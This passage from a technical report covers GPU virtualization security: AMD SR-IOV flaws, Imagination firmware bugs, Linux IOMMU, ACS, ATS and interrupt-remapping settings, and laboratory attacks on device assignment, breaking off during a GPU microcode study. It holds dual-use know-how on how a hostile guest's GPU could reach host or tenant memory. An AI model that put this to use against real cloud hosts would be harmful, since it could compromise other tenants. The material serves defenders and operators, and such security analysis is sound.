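GIM also limits the rate of some requests. According to a comment in the guest driver, the host accepts 15 requests per minute for error counts and then ignores the guest's messages. NVIDIA's manager lacked adequate limits of this kind, a flaw recorded as CVE-2024-0094.

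Guests that share a V710 take turns on the whole GPU, according to AMD's *GPU Partitioning*. AMD's *GIM* (2025) lists this scheduling among the host driver's tasks. The firmware saves one guest's state and loads the next one's. A user's log from XCP-ng, an open source virtualization platform, shows an older version of the GIM driver setting each turn to 7 milliseconds. With four busy guests, each would wait at least 21 milliseconds between turns.

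AMD's accelerators can also divide their compute units into partitions that run at the same time. An administrator can split a single virtual function into two or eight partitions, but these all belong to one guest, so they don't separate one customer from another.

The guest's driver requests "full GPU access" when it starts or shuts down. The other guests can't use the GPU normally while it has this access, so the host needs a time limit in case a hostile guest never releases it.

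### Function-level reset

PCI Express lets software reset one function of a device without resetting the others. The host can use this function-level reset when a guest hangs or before giving the virtual function to another customer. The standard requires the reset to leave no readable secrets from the previous use. On a GPU, the guest's share of card memory must therefore also be erased.

With MxGPU, the guest's driver can request a reset through the mailbox, or GIM can start one after detecting a hang. The driver stops using the GPU and reports that it is ready, GIM resets the virtual function, and the driver sets up the GPU again. A hostile guest may never report that it is ready, or may request resets constantly, so the host can't rely on the guest to cooperate.

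Resetting a virtual function is harder on a GPU than on a network card because guests take turns using the same GPU engines. If one guest hangs an engine, the reset has to clear that guest's work without destroying the other guests' state.

The table shows how much of each step the hardware can enforce by itself.

| Step | What hardware enforces | What depends on firmware or host software |
|---|---|---|
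| **Creating virtual functions** | Only the physical function can create them | GIM chooses the number and their shares |
| **Identifying DMA** | The card attaches a requester ID | The host sets the IOMMU's tables |
| **Register access** | Each function has its own window, and the card blocks forbidden direct access | The host turns on optional blocking; firmware checks indirect access |
| **Card memory** | The card checks each access against the guest's limits | The host sets the limits; firmware or the host erases old data |
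| **Messages** | The card delivers them to the physical function | GIM checks their contents |
| **Scheduling** | The engines switch between guests' work | GIM sets the turns; firmware saves, loads and clears state |
| **Reset** | Reset logic confines the effect to one function | GIM starts the reset and manages the recovery |

### CVE-2024-36332: rebooting the host through GPU registers

In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that an attacker with administrative control of a guest could access GPU registers outside the guest's share and make the host reboot. AMD lists only the V710 as affected. GCVE's *CVE-2024-36332* (2026) classifies the flaw as improper isolation of shared resources on a chip.

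AMD does not name the registers or explain how accessing them reboots the host. One possibility is that the card stops responding, or reports a fatal error on the PCI Express bus, and the server restarts because it can't recover.

The hypervisor's page table may not have helped. It can keep a guest out of another guest's register window, but if the card connects the guest's own window to the wrong register, the page table still permits the access. The IOMMU doesn't check register accesses by the CPU.

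AMD scored the flaw 6.8 under CVSS version 4.0, which rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. AMD rated the loss of availability as high for the vulnerable system and none for other systems. A provider might disagree with the second rating, since a reboot stops every guest on the server, including those that don't use the GPU.

AMD released a fix on November 20, 2025, almost six months before the disclosure. Its bulletin lists no version number and tells customers to contact their AMD representative, so operators can't use the bulletin alone to check whether a server has the fix. AMD doesn't specify whether the fix changes the firmware or the host driver, but it must block the access without changing the circuits of cards already in use.

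### CVE-2025-48508: a reset under the guest's control

The second V710 flaw was in the reset logic of the card's graphics hardware. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-48508* (2026), an attacker with high privileges in a guest could control a reset operation and crash or reset the GPU or the host. The record classifies the fault as an error in a finite state machine, logic that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules.

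AMD has not published its actual reset sequence, but a simplified example might have four states: running, stopping work, resetting and restoring. The hardware should move from "stopping work" to "resetting" only when the guest's transfers have finished. If a guest can trigger that step early, the GPU may lose track of a transfer while the host is still waiting for it, which could crash the host.

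AMD (2026) listed the reset flaw in its February bulletin and credited the report to Microsoft, which rents out virtual machines with V710 cards. But the bulletin mistakenly describes a flaw in a Windows program for removing AMD's software. In May, AMD used almost the same description for a different flaw, CVE-2024-36333, so the February text was probably a copying mistake. NVD's *CVE-2025-48508 Detail* correctly describes the reset flaw.

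The mistake could have affected patching, because an administrator who read only the February bulletin would have seen a desktop problem that requires a user's help, not a way for a customer to crash a shared server. As with CVE-2024-36332, AMD tells V710 owners to contact their representative for the fix.

### Flaws in AMD's AI accelerators

The V710 flaws could interrupt service, but AMD (2025) disclosed a worse one in its MI300A and MI300X AI server products. Both have a JPEG decoder with a register that controls which memory the decoder can access. In CVE-2024-36312, a malicious guest could write to that register and then read and write the physical memory of the host and other guests. AMD scored the flaw 8.8.

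This is a guest-to-host escape that does not need a bug in the host's software. The guest changes the limits on the decoder, which can access memory, then uses it to reach the host. AMD's bulletin does not explain why the IOMMU would not block the transfers. The decoder may have used a requester ID with wider access than the guest's own.

CVE-2024-36323, a related flaw in the same part of the card, let a guest access the registers of JPEG decoders assigned to another guest and potentially read or alter that guest's data. It affected the MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X.

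AMD fixed both flaws in December 2024, in version 6.3 of ROCm, its software for GPU computing. ROCm includes the driver that guests use, but a hostile guest can keep an old driver. The fix can therefore protect other customers only if it also changes something outside the guest's control, such as firmware that the host loads. Operators should ask AMD which component to update on the host.

Two other flaws were in firmware. In CVE-2024-36346, the power management firmware of the MI300A and MI300X did not properly check input from a guest, which could make the GPU reset. In CVE-2026-0427, the firmware did not properly clean up registers that guests share, so a guest with administrative control could access what another guest had left there. AMD lists the MI210, MI300X, MI325X and V710 as affected. GVT-g's host module has to avoid the same mistake each time it switches guests.

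GIM has also had flaws. In CVE-2025-54517, a function that returns diagnostic data could write past the end of a buffer. In CVE-2025-52532, the code did not lock a global variable, so two requests could use it at once and overflow a buffer. To exploit either flaw, an attacker would have to call GIM through an ioctl on the host, so root access in a guest would not be enough.

Maher Azzouzi, a researcher outside AMD, reported both GIM flaws. AMD released fixes for Radeon PRO cards in June 2025, about two months after publishing the current source code, and for Instinct accelerators in September. The timing suggests that the published code may have helped Azzouzi find the flaws, but AMD's bulletin does not describe how they were found.

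### Imagination's firmware flaws

Imagination Technologies designs GPUs that other companies build into their chips. Cyber Security News' *GPU Driver Vulnerabilities in Imagination Let Attackers Gain Kernel Access Remotely* lists its markets as mobile devices, cars and consumer electronics. Cloud providers don't use these GPUs to train or run large AI models. The GPUs usually sit inside a larger chip rather than on a PCI Express card, so they may not use SR-IOV in the strict sense. But they pose a similar problem, because several guests send commands to firmware that can access all the guests' GPU memory.

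In a car, for example, one guest might run the entertainment system while another draws the instrument display. An attacker who took control of the first could try to use the GPU to interfere with the second.

CVE-2024-52938 lets software in a guest's kernel send improper commands that make the firmware write outside the guest's GPU memory. Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds write in PowerVR GPU DDK* (2025) traces it to a function that handles free lists, which record the memory pages available for graphics work. The firmware rebuilds these lists when the GPU recovers from a failure, and a false command can make it write to the wrong place. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-52938* (2025) lists driver versions 1.15 to 24.2 as affected and gives a severity score of 7.8.

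Tenable's *CVE-2024-52939* (2025) describes a flaw with the same effect and the same score. CVE-2024-12577 also lets a guest write outside its GPU memory.

The title of GCVE's *CVE-2024-52937* (2025) refers to a related flaw, an out-of-bounds write through an offset in a command. If a command is meant to change a value within a 1,000-byte buffer, the firmware must reject an offset of 5,000. Otherwise, it writes to memory 5,000 bytes from the start of the buffer, using its own access rights instead of the guest's. Imagination fixed the flaw in version 24.3.

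The guest and the firmware share the memory that holds the commands, so checking an offset is safe only if the guest can't change it afterwards. GVT-g avoided that problem by copying commands before the GPU ran them. Tenable's *CVE-2024-46975* (2025) describes another attack through this shared memory, where a guest could write directly into another guest's GPU memory.

CVE-2025-46708 affects availability instead. A guest can make improper requests that prevent other guests from running work on the GPU. In the car example, the instrument display might freeze even though the attacker can't read or change its data.

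Imagination's fixes may take a long time to reach users because a chipmaker has to adopt the new driver and firmware, and then the phone or car manufacturer has to distribute them.

### Why NVIDIA still needs the vGPU manager

NVIDIA's recent cards support SR-IOV, but its vGPU product still uses the manager on the host. The SR-IOV standard does not cover how to divide GPU memory and computing time, so NVIDIA leaves part of that work to the manager. The manager also handles the guest driver's requests.

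The terms for these features are easy to confuse. CloudRift, a company that rents out GPUs, calls NVIDIA's documentation on the subject "a maze" of overlapping terms in *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV*. A virtual function is the device through which a guest reaches the card. A Multi-Instance GPU partition is a share of the card's hardware. A virtual GPU is the complete product that the guest's driver uses, and it may combine a virtual function with either a partition or time-sliced access to the whole card.

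A virtual function improves isolation by giving the guest a separate requester ID and its own registers for submitting work. The host can also reset the function before assigning it to another guest.

However, a virtual function does not protect the manager's message handlers. It would not have stopped Qian's 2021 escape.

AMD's design also needs a host driver that reads guest messages, so it differs from NVIDIA's partly in degree. Liu's header file defines about a dozen operations between guest and host, while Qian found command numbers as high as 60 in NVIDIA's manager. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one AMD operation can carry several kinds of message. But AMD's guests seem to need the host for fewer tasks, mostly starting up, resetting and handling errors.

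### Is SR-IOV isolation "in hardware"?

AMD's 2016 claim was about memory isolation, but people often describe all of SR-IOV as hardware isolation. The table shows which component failed in each of the main cases.

| Flaw | Attacker starts in | Component that failed | Worst stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36312 (AMD) | Guest | Hardware: protection of a memory control register | Access to the memory of the host and other guests |
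| CVE-2024-36323 (AMD) | Guest or process | Hardware: isolation of JPEG registers | Access to another guest's data |
| CVE-2024-36332 (AMD) | Guest, privileged | Hardware: isolation of GPU registers | Host reboot |
| CVE-2025-48508 (AMD) | Guest, privileged | Hardware: reset logic | Host or GPU crash |
| CVE-2024-36346 (AMD) | Guest, privileged | Power management firmware | GPU reset |
| CVE-2026-0427 (AMD) | Guest, privileged | Firmware that cleans up shared registers | Limited access to resources another guest used |
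| CVE-2025-54517 (AMD) | Host, local user | GIM | Higher privileges on the host |
| CVE-2024-52938, CVE-2024-52939 and CVE-2024-12577 (Imagination) | Guest kernel | GPU firmware | Writes outside the guest's GPU memory |

The AMD cases partly support the claim. AMD's three bulletins explicitly describe six of the listed flaws as exploitable from a guest. Four of these were in hardware, two in firmware and none in GIM. This suggests that the card handles much of the isolation, and that moving it there has protected the host driver from some attacks. The evidence is limited, because the current GIM's code has been public only since 2025 and researchers may find more flaws in it.

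But the phrase also implies that hardware is more trustworthy than software, which these cases do little to support. The worst of AMD's six flaws was in hardware and exposed the host's memory. Firmware is also important. The names of the faulty commands in AMD's bulletins show that firmware on the Secure Processor helps divide the GPU and copies registers for virtual functions. In Imagination's designs, one firmware error was enough to bypass the limits on a guest's memory.

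Flaws in a card can also be harder to fix than flaws in a host program. AMD plans no fix for CVE-2024-21950, an out-of-bounds read in the remote management firmware of four MI300-series products, because the affected code is locked at the factory. According to AMD, that firmware holds no GPU data that an attacker could expose, so the consequences are small. A more serious flaw in locked code might force a provider to stop sharing the card or replace it.

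Giving each guest a whole GPU, as GIM does by default, reduces the risk from guests that share a card, but it would not by itself stop a guest from using a flaw such as CVE-2024-36312 to reach the host's memory.

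## How IOMMU settings decide what a hostile guest's GPU can reach

AMD's JPEG decoder flaw, CVE-2024-36312, exposed host memory even though AMD tells administrators to turn on the IOMMU. An IOMMU stops only the transfers that reach it and that the host's tables forbid. Both conditions depend on settings, several of which administrators often change for speed or compatibility.

The example is an Intel-based Linux server that runs guests with KVM and QEMU and assigns GPUs to them through VFIO. AMD's IOMMU works on the same principles but uses different table formats. The attacker has root in a guest and can choose any address for the GPU's DMA.

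### From requester ID to memory

Intel (2026) describes translation in the specification for its IOMMU, which it calls VT-d. The host keeps the tables in its own memory, and the IOMMU handles each request in five steps:

1. **Identify the device.** The request carries a 16-bit requester ID, made up of an 8-bit bus number, a 5-bit device number and a 3-bit function number.
2. **Find the protection domain.** The bus number selects one of 256 entries in a root table, which points to a second table for that bus. The device and function numbers select one of 256 entries there, called a context entry. It gives the device's protection domain, an isolated environment with its own page tables. VFIO normally gives each guest its own domain.
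3. **Walk the page tables.** There are usually four levels, and each table has 512 entries. Nine bits of the address select an entry at each level, and the last entry gives the real address of a 4 KiB page. An entry higher up can also map 2 MiB or 1 GiB at once.
4. **Check permission.** A write needs write permission in every entry along the way, and a read needs read permission.
5. **Forward or fault.** The IOMMU sends a permitted request to the real address. It blocks any other request and reports a fault to the host.

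QEMU has VFIO fill in these page tables before the guest starts using the GPU. For each block of guest memory, QEMU passes VFIO the guest-physical address and the matching address in QEMU's own process. VFIO pins the pages and maps them. The device generally can't retry a transfer after a fault, so the host maps all of the guest's memory in advance.

This arrangement also limits an attacker who has taken over a confined QEMU process. VFIO maps only memory that the process can already use, so the attacker can't simply use VFIO to add the kernel's memory to the GPU's tables.

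### Two writes from a guest with 16 GiB

Suppose the guest's memory occupies guest-physical addresses 0 to 16 GiB. (A real virtual machine leaves a gap below 4 GiB for device registers.) The guest's GPU is function 0 of device 0 on bus 65, so its requester ID is 65 × 256 = 16,640.

The attacker first programs the GPU to write to address 6 GiB + 5 MiB. The IOMMU looks up bus 65, then device 0 and function 0, and finds the guest's domain. Each entry at the four levels of the page tables covers 512 GiB, 1 GiB, 2 MiB and 4 KiB respectively, so the IOMMU uses entries 0, 6, 2 and 256. The last two account for the extra 5 MiB (2 × 2 MiB + 256 × 4 KiB). The final entry permits writing and gives a real address of, say, 41 GiB. That page belongs to the guest, so the attacker has changed only the guest's own memory.

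The second write is to 20 GiB. The IOMMU again uses entry 0 at the first level, but at the second level it needs entry 20, and VFIO has filled in only entries 0 to 15. An empty entry grants no permission, so the IOMMU blocks the write. Repeated faults from one guest are worth investigating, although a buggy driver can also cause them.

The table shows how the results change if the IOMMU is off or its tables are wrong.

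| State of the IOMMU | Write to 6 GiB + 5 MiB | Write to 20 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| **On, with correct tables** | Changes the guest's own page at 41 GiB | Blocked, with a fault |
| **Off** | Changes whatever is at real address 6 GiB + 5 MiB | Changes whatever is at real address 20 GiB |
| **On, but the GPU's context entry bypasses translation** | Same as off | Same as off |
| **On, but with an old entry for 20 GiB** | Changes the guest's own page at 41 GiB | Changes a page that now belongs to someone else |

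With the IOMMU off, the first write is as dangerous as the second because the GPU uses guest-physical addresses as host-physical ones. Even an honest guest would soon corrupt the host, so administrators would probably notice. The old entry in the last row is harder to detect because an honest guest would never use its address. The entry could remain if the guest once had 24 GiB and a bug kept the host from removing it when the host took 8 GiB back.

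### Turning the IOMMU on

The server's firmware has to enable the IOMMU, and then Linux has to use it. The Linux kernel documentation lists intel_iommu=on and intel_iommu=off among the boot options for Intel systems, and amd_iommu=off for AMD systems. Li notes in *iommu/amd*, a patch proposed in March 2026, that Linux typically enables AMD's IOMMU by default but often leaves Intel's disabled.

VFIO does not assign a device without an IOMMU unless an administrator enables its "no-IOMMU" mode through a parameter with "unsafe" in its name. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this mode is for device drivers that run as ordinary host programs. Anyone who controls a device in this mode can overwrite the host's kernel, so the mode is unsuitable for a server with untrusted tenants.

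Another option, intel_iommu=igfx_off, affects only integrated graphics. If the integrated GPU has its own IOMMU unit, the option leaves that unit off and the GPU uses physical addresses. The Linux kernel documentation suggests trying it when graphics devices misbehave. On a server with GVT-g, it would remove the last check after the shadow page tables, and an administrator might forget to undo the setting once the graphics worked.

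### Groups and traffic between devices

Servers often connect several GPUs to the processor through a PCI Express switch. The switch forwards each request by its address. If the address belongs to another card's registers, the switch may deliver the request straight to that card. The IOMMU is in or near the processor, so a request delivered this way never reaches it.

Suppose a second GPU, assigned to another guest, has its registers at real address 240 GiB. The attacker programs the first GPU to write there. The IOMMU would block this address because the map for the attacker's guest ends at 16 GiB, but the switch sends the write directly to the second GPU, so the IOMMU never checks it. The attacker might then be able to change the second GPU's page tables or read its memory.

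Access Control Services (ACS) is a set of PCI Express controls that can prevent this. One makes a switch send traffic between devices up to the root complex, the hardware that connects PCI Express to the processor and memory. There, the IOMMU must translate the address before the hardware decides whether it refers to another device. Another control rejects requester IDs that can't belong to a device behind a given port. Intel recommends enabling ACS on root ports to stop devices from using each other's IDs.

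The Linux kernel documentation says that the IOMMU does not translate peer-to-peer transactions, which seems to contradict Intel's specification. Intel is probably describing only requests that reach the root complex, while a switch can deliver others directly to another device. Linux therefore avoids giving host drivers DMA addresses that match a card's registers. This prevents accidental matches, but a hostile guest can still choose such an address.

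Linux also sorts devices into IOMMU groups, which are sets of devices that the system can isolate from all others, though not necessarily from each other. If two GPUs are behind a switch without ACS, Linux puts them in the same group. The functions of a single card may share a group if they can communicate internally. Devices behind an older PCI bridge share a group because the bridge can replace their requester IDs with its own.

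VFIO allows only one DMA owner per group, so the two GPUs must go to the same guest, and the host can't use one while a guest has the other. This is inconvenient on cheaper motherboards, where a group may contain many unrelated devices.

Some administrators get around the restriction with the "ACS override", an unofficial kernel patch that makes Linux treat devices as separate even if the hardware does not report that it isolates them. The patch changes the groups but not how the switch routes traffic, so the attacker's write to 240 GiB would still reach the other GPU. Some hardware does isolate devices without reporting it, and Linux has a list of known cases. An administrator who uses the override on any other hardware is guessing that the devices are isolated, a risk that the owner of a home computer may accept but a cloud provider should not.

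ACS can also slow transfers between GPUs by sending them through the root complex, so guides for AI clusters without virtual machines often recommend turning it off. An operator who later rents such a server to separate tenants has to turn it back on. Linux has an official option that stops the redirection at chosen bridges. Unlike the override, this option can make IOMMU groups larger, so VFIO keeps the affected devices together.

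Some GPUs exchange data over private links instead. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* explains that Instinct accelerators use XGMI links, not PCI Express, for direct transfers between cards. NVIDIA's NVLink has a similar purpose. ACS does not control these links, so the provider must configure them to match how cards are assigned to guests.

### Address Translation Services

The IOMMU caches recent translations, but many devices share that cache. With Address Translation Services (ATS), a device can request a translation, keep its own copy and mark later requests as already translated. In the example, the GPU would request the translation for 6 GiB + 5 MiB, receive 41 GiB and then write directly to 41 GiB. The IOMMU normally lets marked requests through without checking the page tables.

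This makes the card part of the host's memory protection. If an attacker could make the card mark a write to the address 50 GiB, the write would reach that real address, whoever owned the memory. Root access in a guest does not normally allow this because the card's hardware sets the mark. The attacker would need to control the relevant firmware, find a register that affects the mark or attach a malicious device.

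Intel requires devices built into its own chips to store address translations in a part separate from the one that runs software and firmware. That software and firmware must not be able to read or change the translations. A provider that uses another company's GPU card depends on that company to have taken similar care.

Linux uses ATS by default where the card and the server support it, except for devices it marks as untrusted. An administrator can disable ATS with the boot option pci=noats, though this slows cards that benefit from it. With ATS off, the IOMMU rejects requests marked as translated. ACS can also block them at the root port.

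In August 2024, Intel added a compromise called the Host Permission Table to its specification. The table lists the pages a device may read or write, and the IOMMU checks the real address of a marked request against it. This check would block the write to 50 GiB unless the host had permitted that page. However, marked requests that use the cache protocol of Compute Express Link (CXL), a newer way to attach devices, still reach memory without any check. Support for the table is optional, so operators need to confirm that both the processor and the hypervisor have it.

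### Interrupt remapping

Modern devices signal an interrupt by writing 4 bytes to a special address range just below 4 GiB. On Intel systems, the IOMMU treats such a write as an interrupt even if the page tables map that address to memory. Correct page tables therefore don't stop a guest from forging interrupts.

Without interrupt remapping, the memory write a device uses to signal an interrupt specifies which processor to interrupt and which interrupt to raise. Intel notes that any DMA-capable device can then send interrupts "with arbitrary attributes". A guest could make its GPU imitate another device's interrupt or one that the host's processors use to signal each other. The host's handler would then run at the wrong time, which could crash the server or help with a larger attack.

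With interrupt remapping, the device's interrupt write contains an index into a table of up to 65,536 entries. The host's entry, rather than the device, determines which processor receives the interrupt and which interrupt it is. The IOMMU also checks that the device's requester ID matches the entry. Suppose the GPU owns entries 300 to 307 and a network card owns entry 412. If the guest makes the GPU write index 412, the IOMMU blocks the interrupt because that entry does not match the GPU's requester ID, 16,640.

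Linux enables interrupt remapping by default on systems that support it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the boot option intremap=off disables it, while intremap=nosid keeps the table but skips the ID check. With nosid, the GPU could use entry 412 to raise the network card's interrupt, but it still couldn't raise an interrupt that has no entry.

VFIO does not assign devices on a system without interrupt remapping unless the administrator sets allow_unsafe_interrupts. Some instructions for older computers recommend this setting to make passthrough work, but it should be off wherever the guest may be hostile. Even with remapping, a guest can raise its own interrupts very often, and the host has to tolerate them.

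### Strict and lazy invalidation

After the host removes an entry from the page tables, the IOMMU may still have the old translation in its cache. The host must then invalidate the cached copy, which means making the IOMMU discard it. The boot option iommu.strict controls when Linux does this for its own drivers. In strict mode, as described in the kernel patch *iommu*, Linux invalidates the translation as part of removing the mapping. In lazy mode, the usual default on x86 servers, Linux delays invalidation and does it for many removals at once.

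Suppose a host driver finishes with a buffer, and the kernel reuses the page for a password 1 millisecond later. If the invalidation happens 10 milliseconds after the driver finishes, the device can read the password for 9 milliseconds.

The kernel developer Robin Murphy, replying to Li, argued that lazy mode still provides nearly all of the IOMMU's protection. Strict mode adds protection only for memory that the device was once allowed to use. His argument is reasonable for an ordinary network card but weaker for a GPU that takes work from a hostile guest, because the attacker can keep reading an old buffer and wait for the kernel to reuse it.

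For a GPU assigned through VFIO, the choice between strict and lazy invalidation makes little difference, because VFIO waits for the invalidation to finish before it releases a guest's pages. The choice matters more for a mediated GPU that uses the host driver's mappings. In lazy mode, such a GPU may briefly keep access to a page that the host has already given to another guest.

With ATS, the card also keeps a copy of the translation, so the host must tell it to discard that copy and wait for confirmation. A compromised card could confirm without discarding the copy, and strict mode would not prevent that.

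### Identity mapping and "iommu=pt"

With identity mapping, the IOMMU leaves every address unchanged, so a request for address 41 GiB goes to real address 41 GiB. Under Intel's specification, the IOMMU in this mode checks only that the address is not too large for the machine, not whether the device has permission to read or write there. Administrators turn on identity mapping with the boot option iommu=pt, usually to speed up network cards and disks.

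The iommu=pt option changes the default domain, which Linux uses for devices that the host keeps. When VFIO assigns a GPU to a guest, it moves the GPU into a separate domain with the guest's own page tables, so the attacker's write to 20 GiB fails with or without iommu=pt. GPU passthrough doesn't require the option. Some people assume that it does, or that the option removes the IOMMU's protection from guests' GPUs, because "pt" stands for "passthrough".

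Deacon, who introduced the newer iommu.passthrough option, explained that it is meant to let host drivers bypass the IOMMU while keeping translation for users such as VFIO, which need it to isolate devices. Roedel later documented the same option for x86 systems. Intel (2024) recommends iommu=pt in a tuning guide for its network cards because it speeds up the host's traffic while virtual machines keep the benefits of VT-d.

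Li wanted to make identity mapping the default for AMD systems, partly because many manuals already recommended it. Murphy agreed that VFIO would be unaffected but rejected the patch, saying it would silently make AMD systems less secure. The objection is sound, because the change would have given devices on the host unrestricted access to memory. A flaw in a network card's firmware, for example, could then have exposed every guest.

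AMD's option amd_iommu=force_isolation sounds as if it would prevent this, but the Linux kernel documentation states that it does not override iommu=pt.

### When a card returns to the host

Identity mapping becomes a risk with a passthrough GPU once the guest shuts down. VFIO turns off the card's DMA in configuration space and tries to reset the card, and Linux then returns the card to its default domain. With iommu=pt, this domain is identity-mapped, so the card can access all of the host's memory.

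The host is at risk once the card can start transfers again, for example when the provider loads the normal GPU driver to erase the card's memory or test it. If the previous customer altered the firmware or left a setting that survives the reset, the card could overwrite the host's kernel.

According to the kernel's help text for the *Passthrough* option, "trusted" devices get unrestricted access. Linux bases this trust on how the device is connected. It can mark a device on an external port, such as Thunderbolt, as untrusted, but it treats a GPU in an internal slot as trusted even if a hostile customer has just used it.

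Without identity mapping, the returned card could reach only the buffers the host's driver maps for it. This is much safer, but the driver would still have to handle messages from firmware that the customer may have altered.

Providers can avoid loading the driver on the host by leaving the card attached to VFIO and cleaning it from a temporary virtual machine that contains no secrets. Linux also lets administrators set the default domain for each group, so they can use identity mapping for a network card and translation for the GPUs.

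### How the IOMMU's role differs among the three mechanisms

The IOMMU is most effective with passthrough, because the card has only one guest and the IOMMU's tables match that guest's memory.

With SR-IOV, the host can give each virtual function its own IOMMU domain, but this works only if the card sends the right requester IDs. ACS can reject an ID from the wrong bus, but it can't detect one virtual function using another's ID on the same bus.

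The physical function stays with the host, so iommu=pt does apply to it. If a flaw let a guest send requests under the physical function's ID, identity mapping would expose all of the server's memory. Translation would limit the damage to the host driver's buffers. AMD's JPEG decoder flaw may have let a guest send such requests.

A mediated GPU without virtual functions uses one requester ID for all its guests. The card's domain may therefore contain pages from all of them, and the IOMMU can't distinguish one guest's writes from another's. Because the host keeps the physical card, iommu=pt affects this type of virtual GPU and also removes the IOMMU's protection of the hypervisor.

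Intel's Scalable I/O Virtualization can separate guests that share a requester ID. The device tags each guest's requests with a different Process Address Space Identifier (PASID), a 20-bit number that selects a set of page tables. The IOMMU can then isolate the guests if the device attaches the right PASID and the host runs the IOMMU in "scalable" mode.

None of these methods lets the IOMMU divide the memory inside a card. Suppose two guests each have 24 GB of a 48 GB card, and the first guest's program tries to read from the second guest's half. The request never leaves the card, so only the card's own limits can block it.

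The IOMMU doesn't check the contents of a permitted write, so an attacker may be able to harm the host through memory that the GPU shares with a driver. Researchers have also defeated active IOMMUs in laboratory experiments.

### Settings, defaults and consequences

The defaults below are for Linux on x86 servers. Distributions and cloud providers may change them.

| Setting | Usual default | Consequence |
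|---|---|---|
| **IOMMU** | On for AMD; often off for Intel | If off, VFIO normally refuses to assign the GPU |
| **VFIO's no-IOMMU mode** | Off | If on, whoever controls the device can reach any host memory |
| **intel_iommu=igfx_off** | Not set | If set, an integrated GPU with its own IOMMU unit uses real addresses without a check |
| **ACS and IOMMU groups** | Linux enables ACS where available and groups devices it can't isolate | Devices in one group can't go to different guests |
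| **ACS override** | Not in the official kernel | If used, one guest's GPU may reach another's registers without passing the IOMMU |
| **ATS** | On where supported, except for untrusted devices | A compromised card may reach any real address, unless a Host Permission Table blocks it |
| **Interrupt remapping** | On where supported | If off, a guest can use its GPU to forge interrupts |
| **intremap=nosid** | Not set | If set, a guest's GPU can trigger other devices' interrupts |
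| **Invalidation mode** | Lazy | Devices under host drivers, including some mediated GPUs, briefly keep access to old buffers |
| **iommu=pt** | Not set | If set, devices the host keeps can reach all memory, including mediated GPUs, physical functions and returned cards; GPUs assigned through VFIO stay confined |

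## Laboratory attacks on device assignment and the IOMMU, 2014 to 2019

Three research projects from this period tested how far an IOMMU protects a computer from its own devices. Each gave the attacker a different starting point: root in a guest, temporary control of the host's kernel, or a malicious device plugged into the machine. None of the researchers attacked a host from a guest with an assigned GPU, so their results apply only partly to cloud GPUs.

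### A guest with an assigned network card

By 2014, researchers had proposed many ways to break out of a guest through an assigned device but had tried few of them on real systems. In *On the Feasibility of Software Attacks on Commodity Virtual Machine Monitors*, Pék, Lanzi and colleagues repeated the known attacks and added two of their own. They used Xen 4.2 and KVM 3.5, then the latest versions, on a computer with an Intel processor. The attacker had full control of a guest and used a modified driver for its Intel network card. The researchers kept DMA translation on throughout and varied interrupt remapping and other protections.

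| Attack from the guest | Earlier evidence | Result in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Change another device's configuration space** | Worked against an old version of Xen | Reached only the guest's own devices |
| **Move the card's registers on top of another device's** | Proposed but untested | Disrupted devices without giving access to another guest's; in one case KVM shut down the guest |
| **Write to another device's registers** | Proposed but untested | Worked only between two devices of the same guest |
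| **Use DMA to reach memory outside the guest** | Worked on an old version of Xen without DMA translation, from its privileged management guest | The IOMMU kept the card within the guest's memory |
| **Send a malformed interrupt message** | New | Raised a hardware error on the host |

For the DMA test, the researchers set the card to receive its own transmissions and had it send data from an address they chose, so any memory the card could read would come back to the guest as a network packet. The IOMMU blocked attempts to read another guest's memory. The card could read memory belonging to another driver in the same guest, but an attacker with root could already read that.

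The configuration attacks failed because the hypervisor handled configuration accesses in software and let the guest address only its own devices. With the protections turned on, most of the escapes researchers had feared did not work, which supports the basic design of passthrough.

### The malformed interrupt

Pék and colleagues found the successful attack with a fuzzer that made the network card send unusual interrupt messages. It worked when a message had the wrong length or carried an interrupt number that devices may not use. The attack had four steps:

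1. The guest makes its card send the malformed message.
2. The server's chipset correctly rejects the message, but also records a system error.
3. If the server reports such errors, the chipset sends the host's processor a non-maskable interrupt (NMI), which normally signals a serious hardware fault.
4. The host responds as though its hardware had failed.

Interrupt remapping does not stop this because it checks interrupts from devices, and the NMI comes from the chipset.

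Depending on its settings, the host may halt or log a fault that did not occur. Pék and colleagues reproduced the halt. The false log entry might lead an administrator to replace a working motherboard. Earlier researchers had used forged interrupts to run code in Xen, but their method needed an interrupt handler that changed a saved value, and hardware interrupt handlers such as the NMI's do not. Pék and colleagues therefore demonstrated a way to crash the host, but not to take control of it.

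The flaw is listed as CVE-2013-3495, and the Xen developers published advisory XSA-59. The host can stop the chipset from reporting system errors, but this also hides real faults. It can instead suppress only the errors that malformed messages cause, but in 2014 this required a software patch for each new chipset or processor. Intel and the Xen developers had no complete solution at the time. An up-to-date hypervisor may still lack the patch for a new chipset, so operators should check whether their hypervisor covers theirs.

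The attack would probably work from a GPU too, because it depends on the server's chipset and a GPU can also write interrupt messages. A crash would stop every guest on the server.

The same study found that KVM relied on the BIOS's description of the hardware to check for IOMMU support. On another computer, KVM at first refused to assign the network card but allowed it after a BIOS update, although the motherboard's chipset did not support an IOMMU. An administrator could therefore believe that a device was isolated when the protection was incomplete.

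Pék and colleagues also warned about devices that the host can't reset. A guest could leave such a device repeatedly writing to an address that the IOMMU blocks. When the host takes the device back and gives it access to host memory, the same writes would succeed. This is a concern for any GPU that does not reset reliably.

### Malicious microcode on an NVIDIA GPU

Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, used a GPU to hide malware from the host's security software. Their attacker first had to load a module into the host's kernel, which normally requires root or a kernel exploit. The attacker then gave up this privilege and kept only an ordinary account, aiming to regain control later without leaving obvious traces.

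NVIDIA GPUs contain several small auxiliary processors, called Falcons, for tasks such as power management. The driver loads their microcode, a form of GPU firmware, each time it starts the card. Some Falcons can copy data to and from GPU memory and main memory. The researchers used an NVIDIA Tesla C2075 and chose one of these Falcons, which helps the GPU switch between programs.

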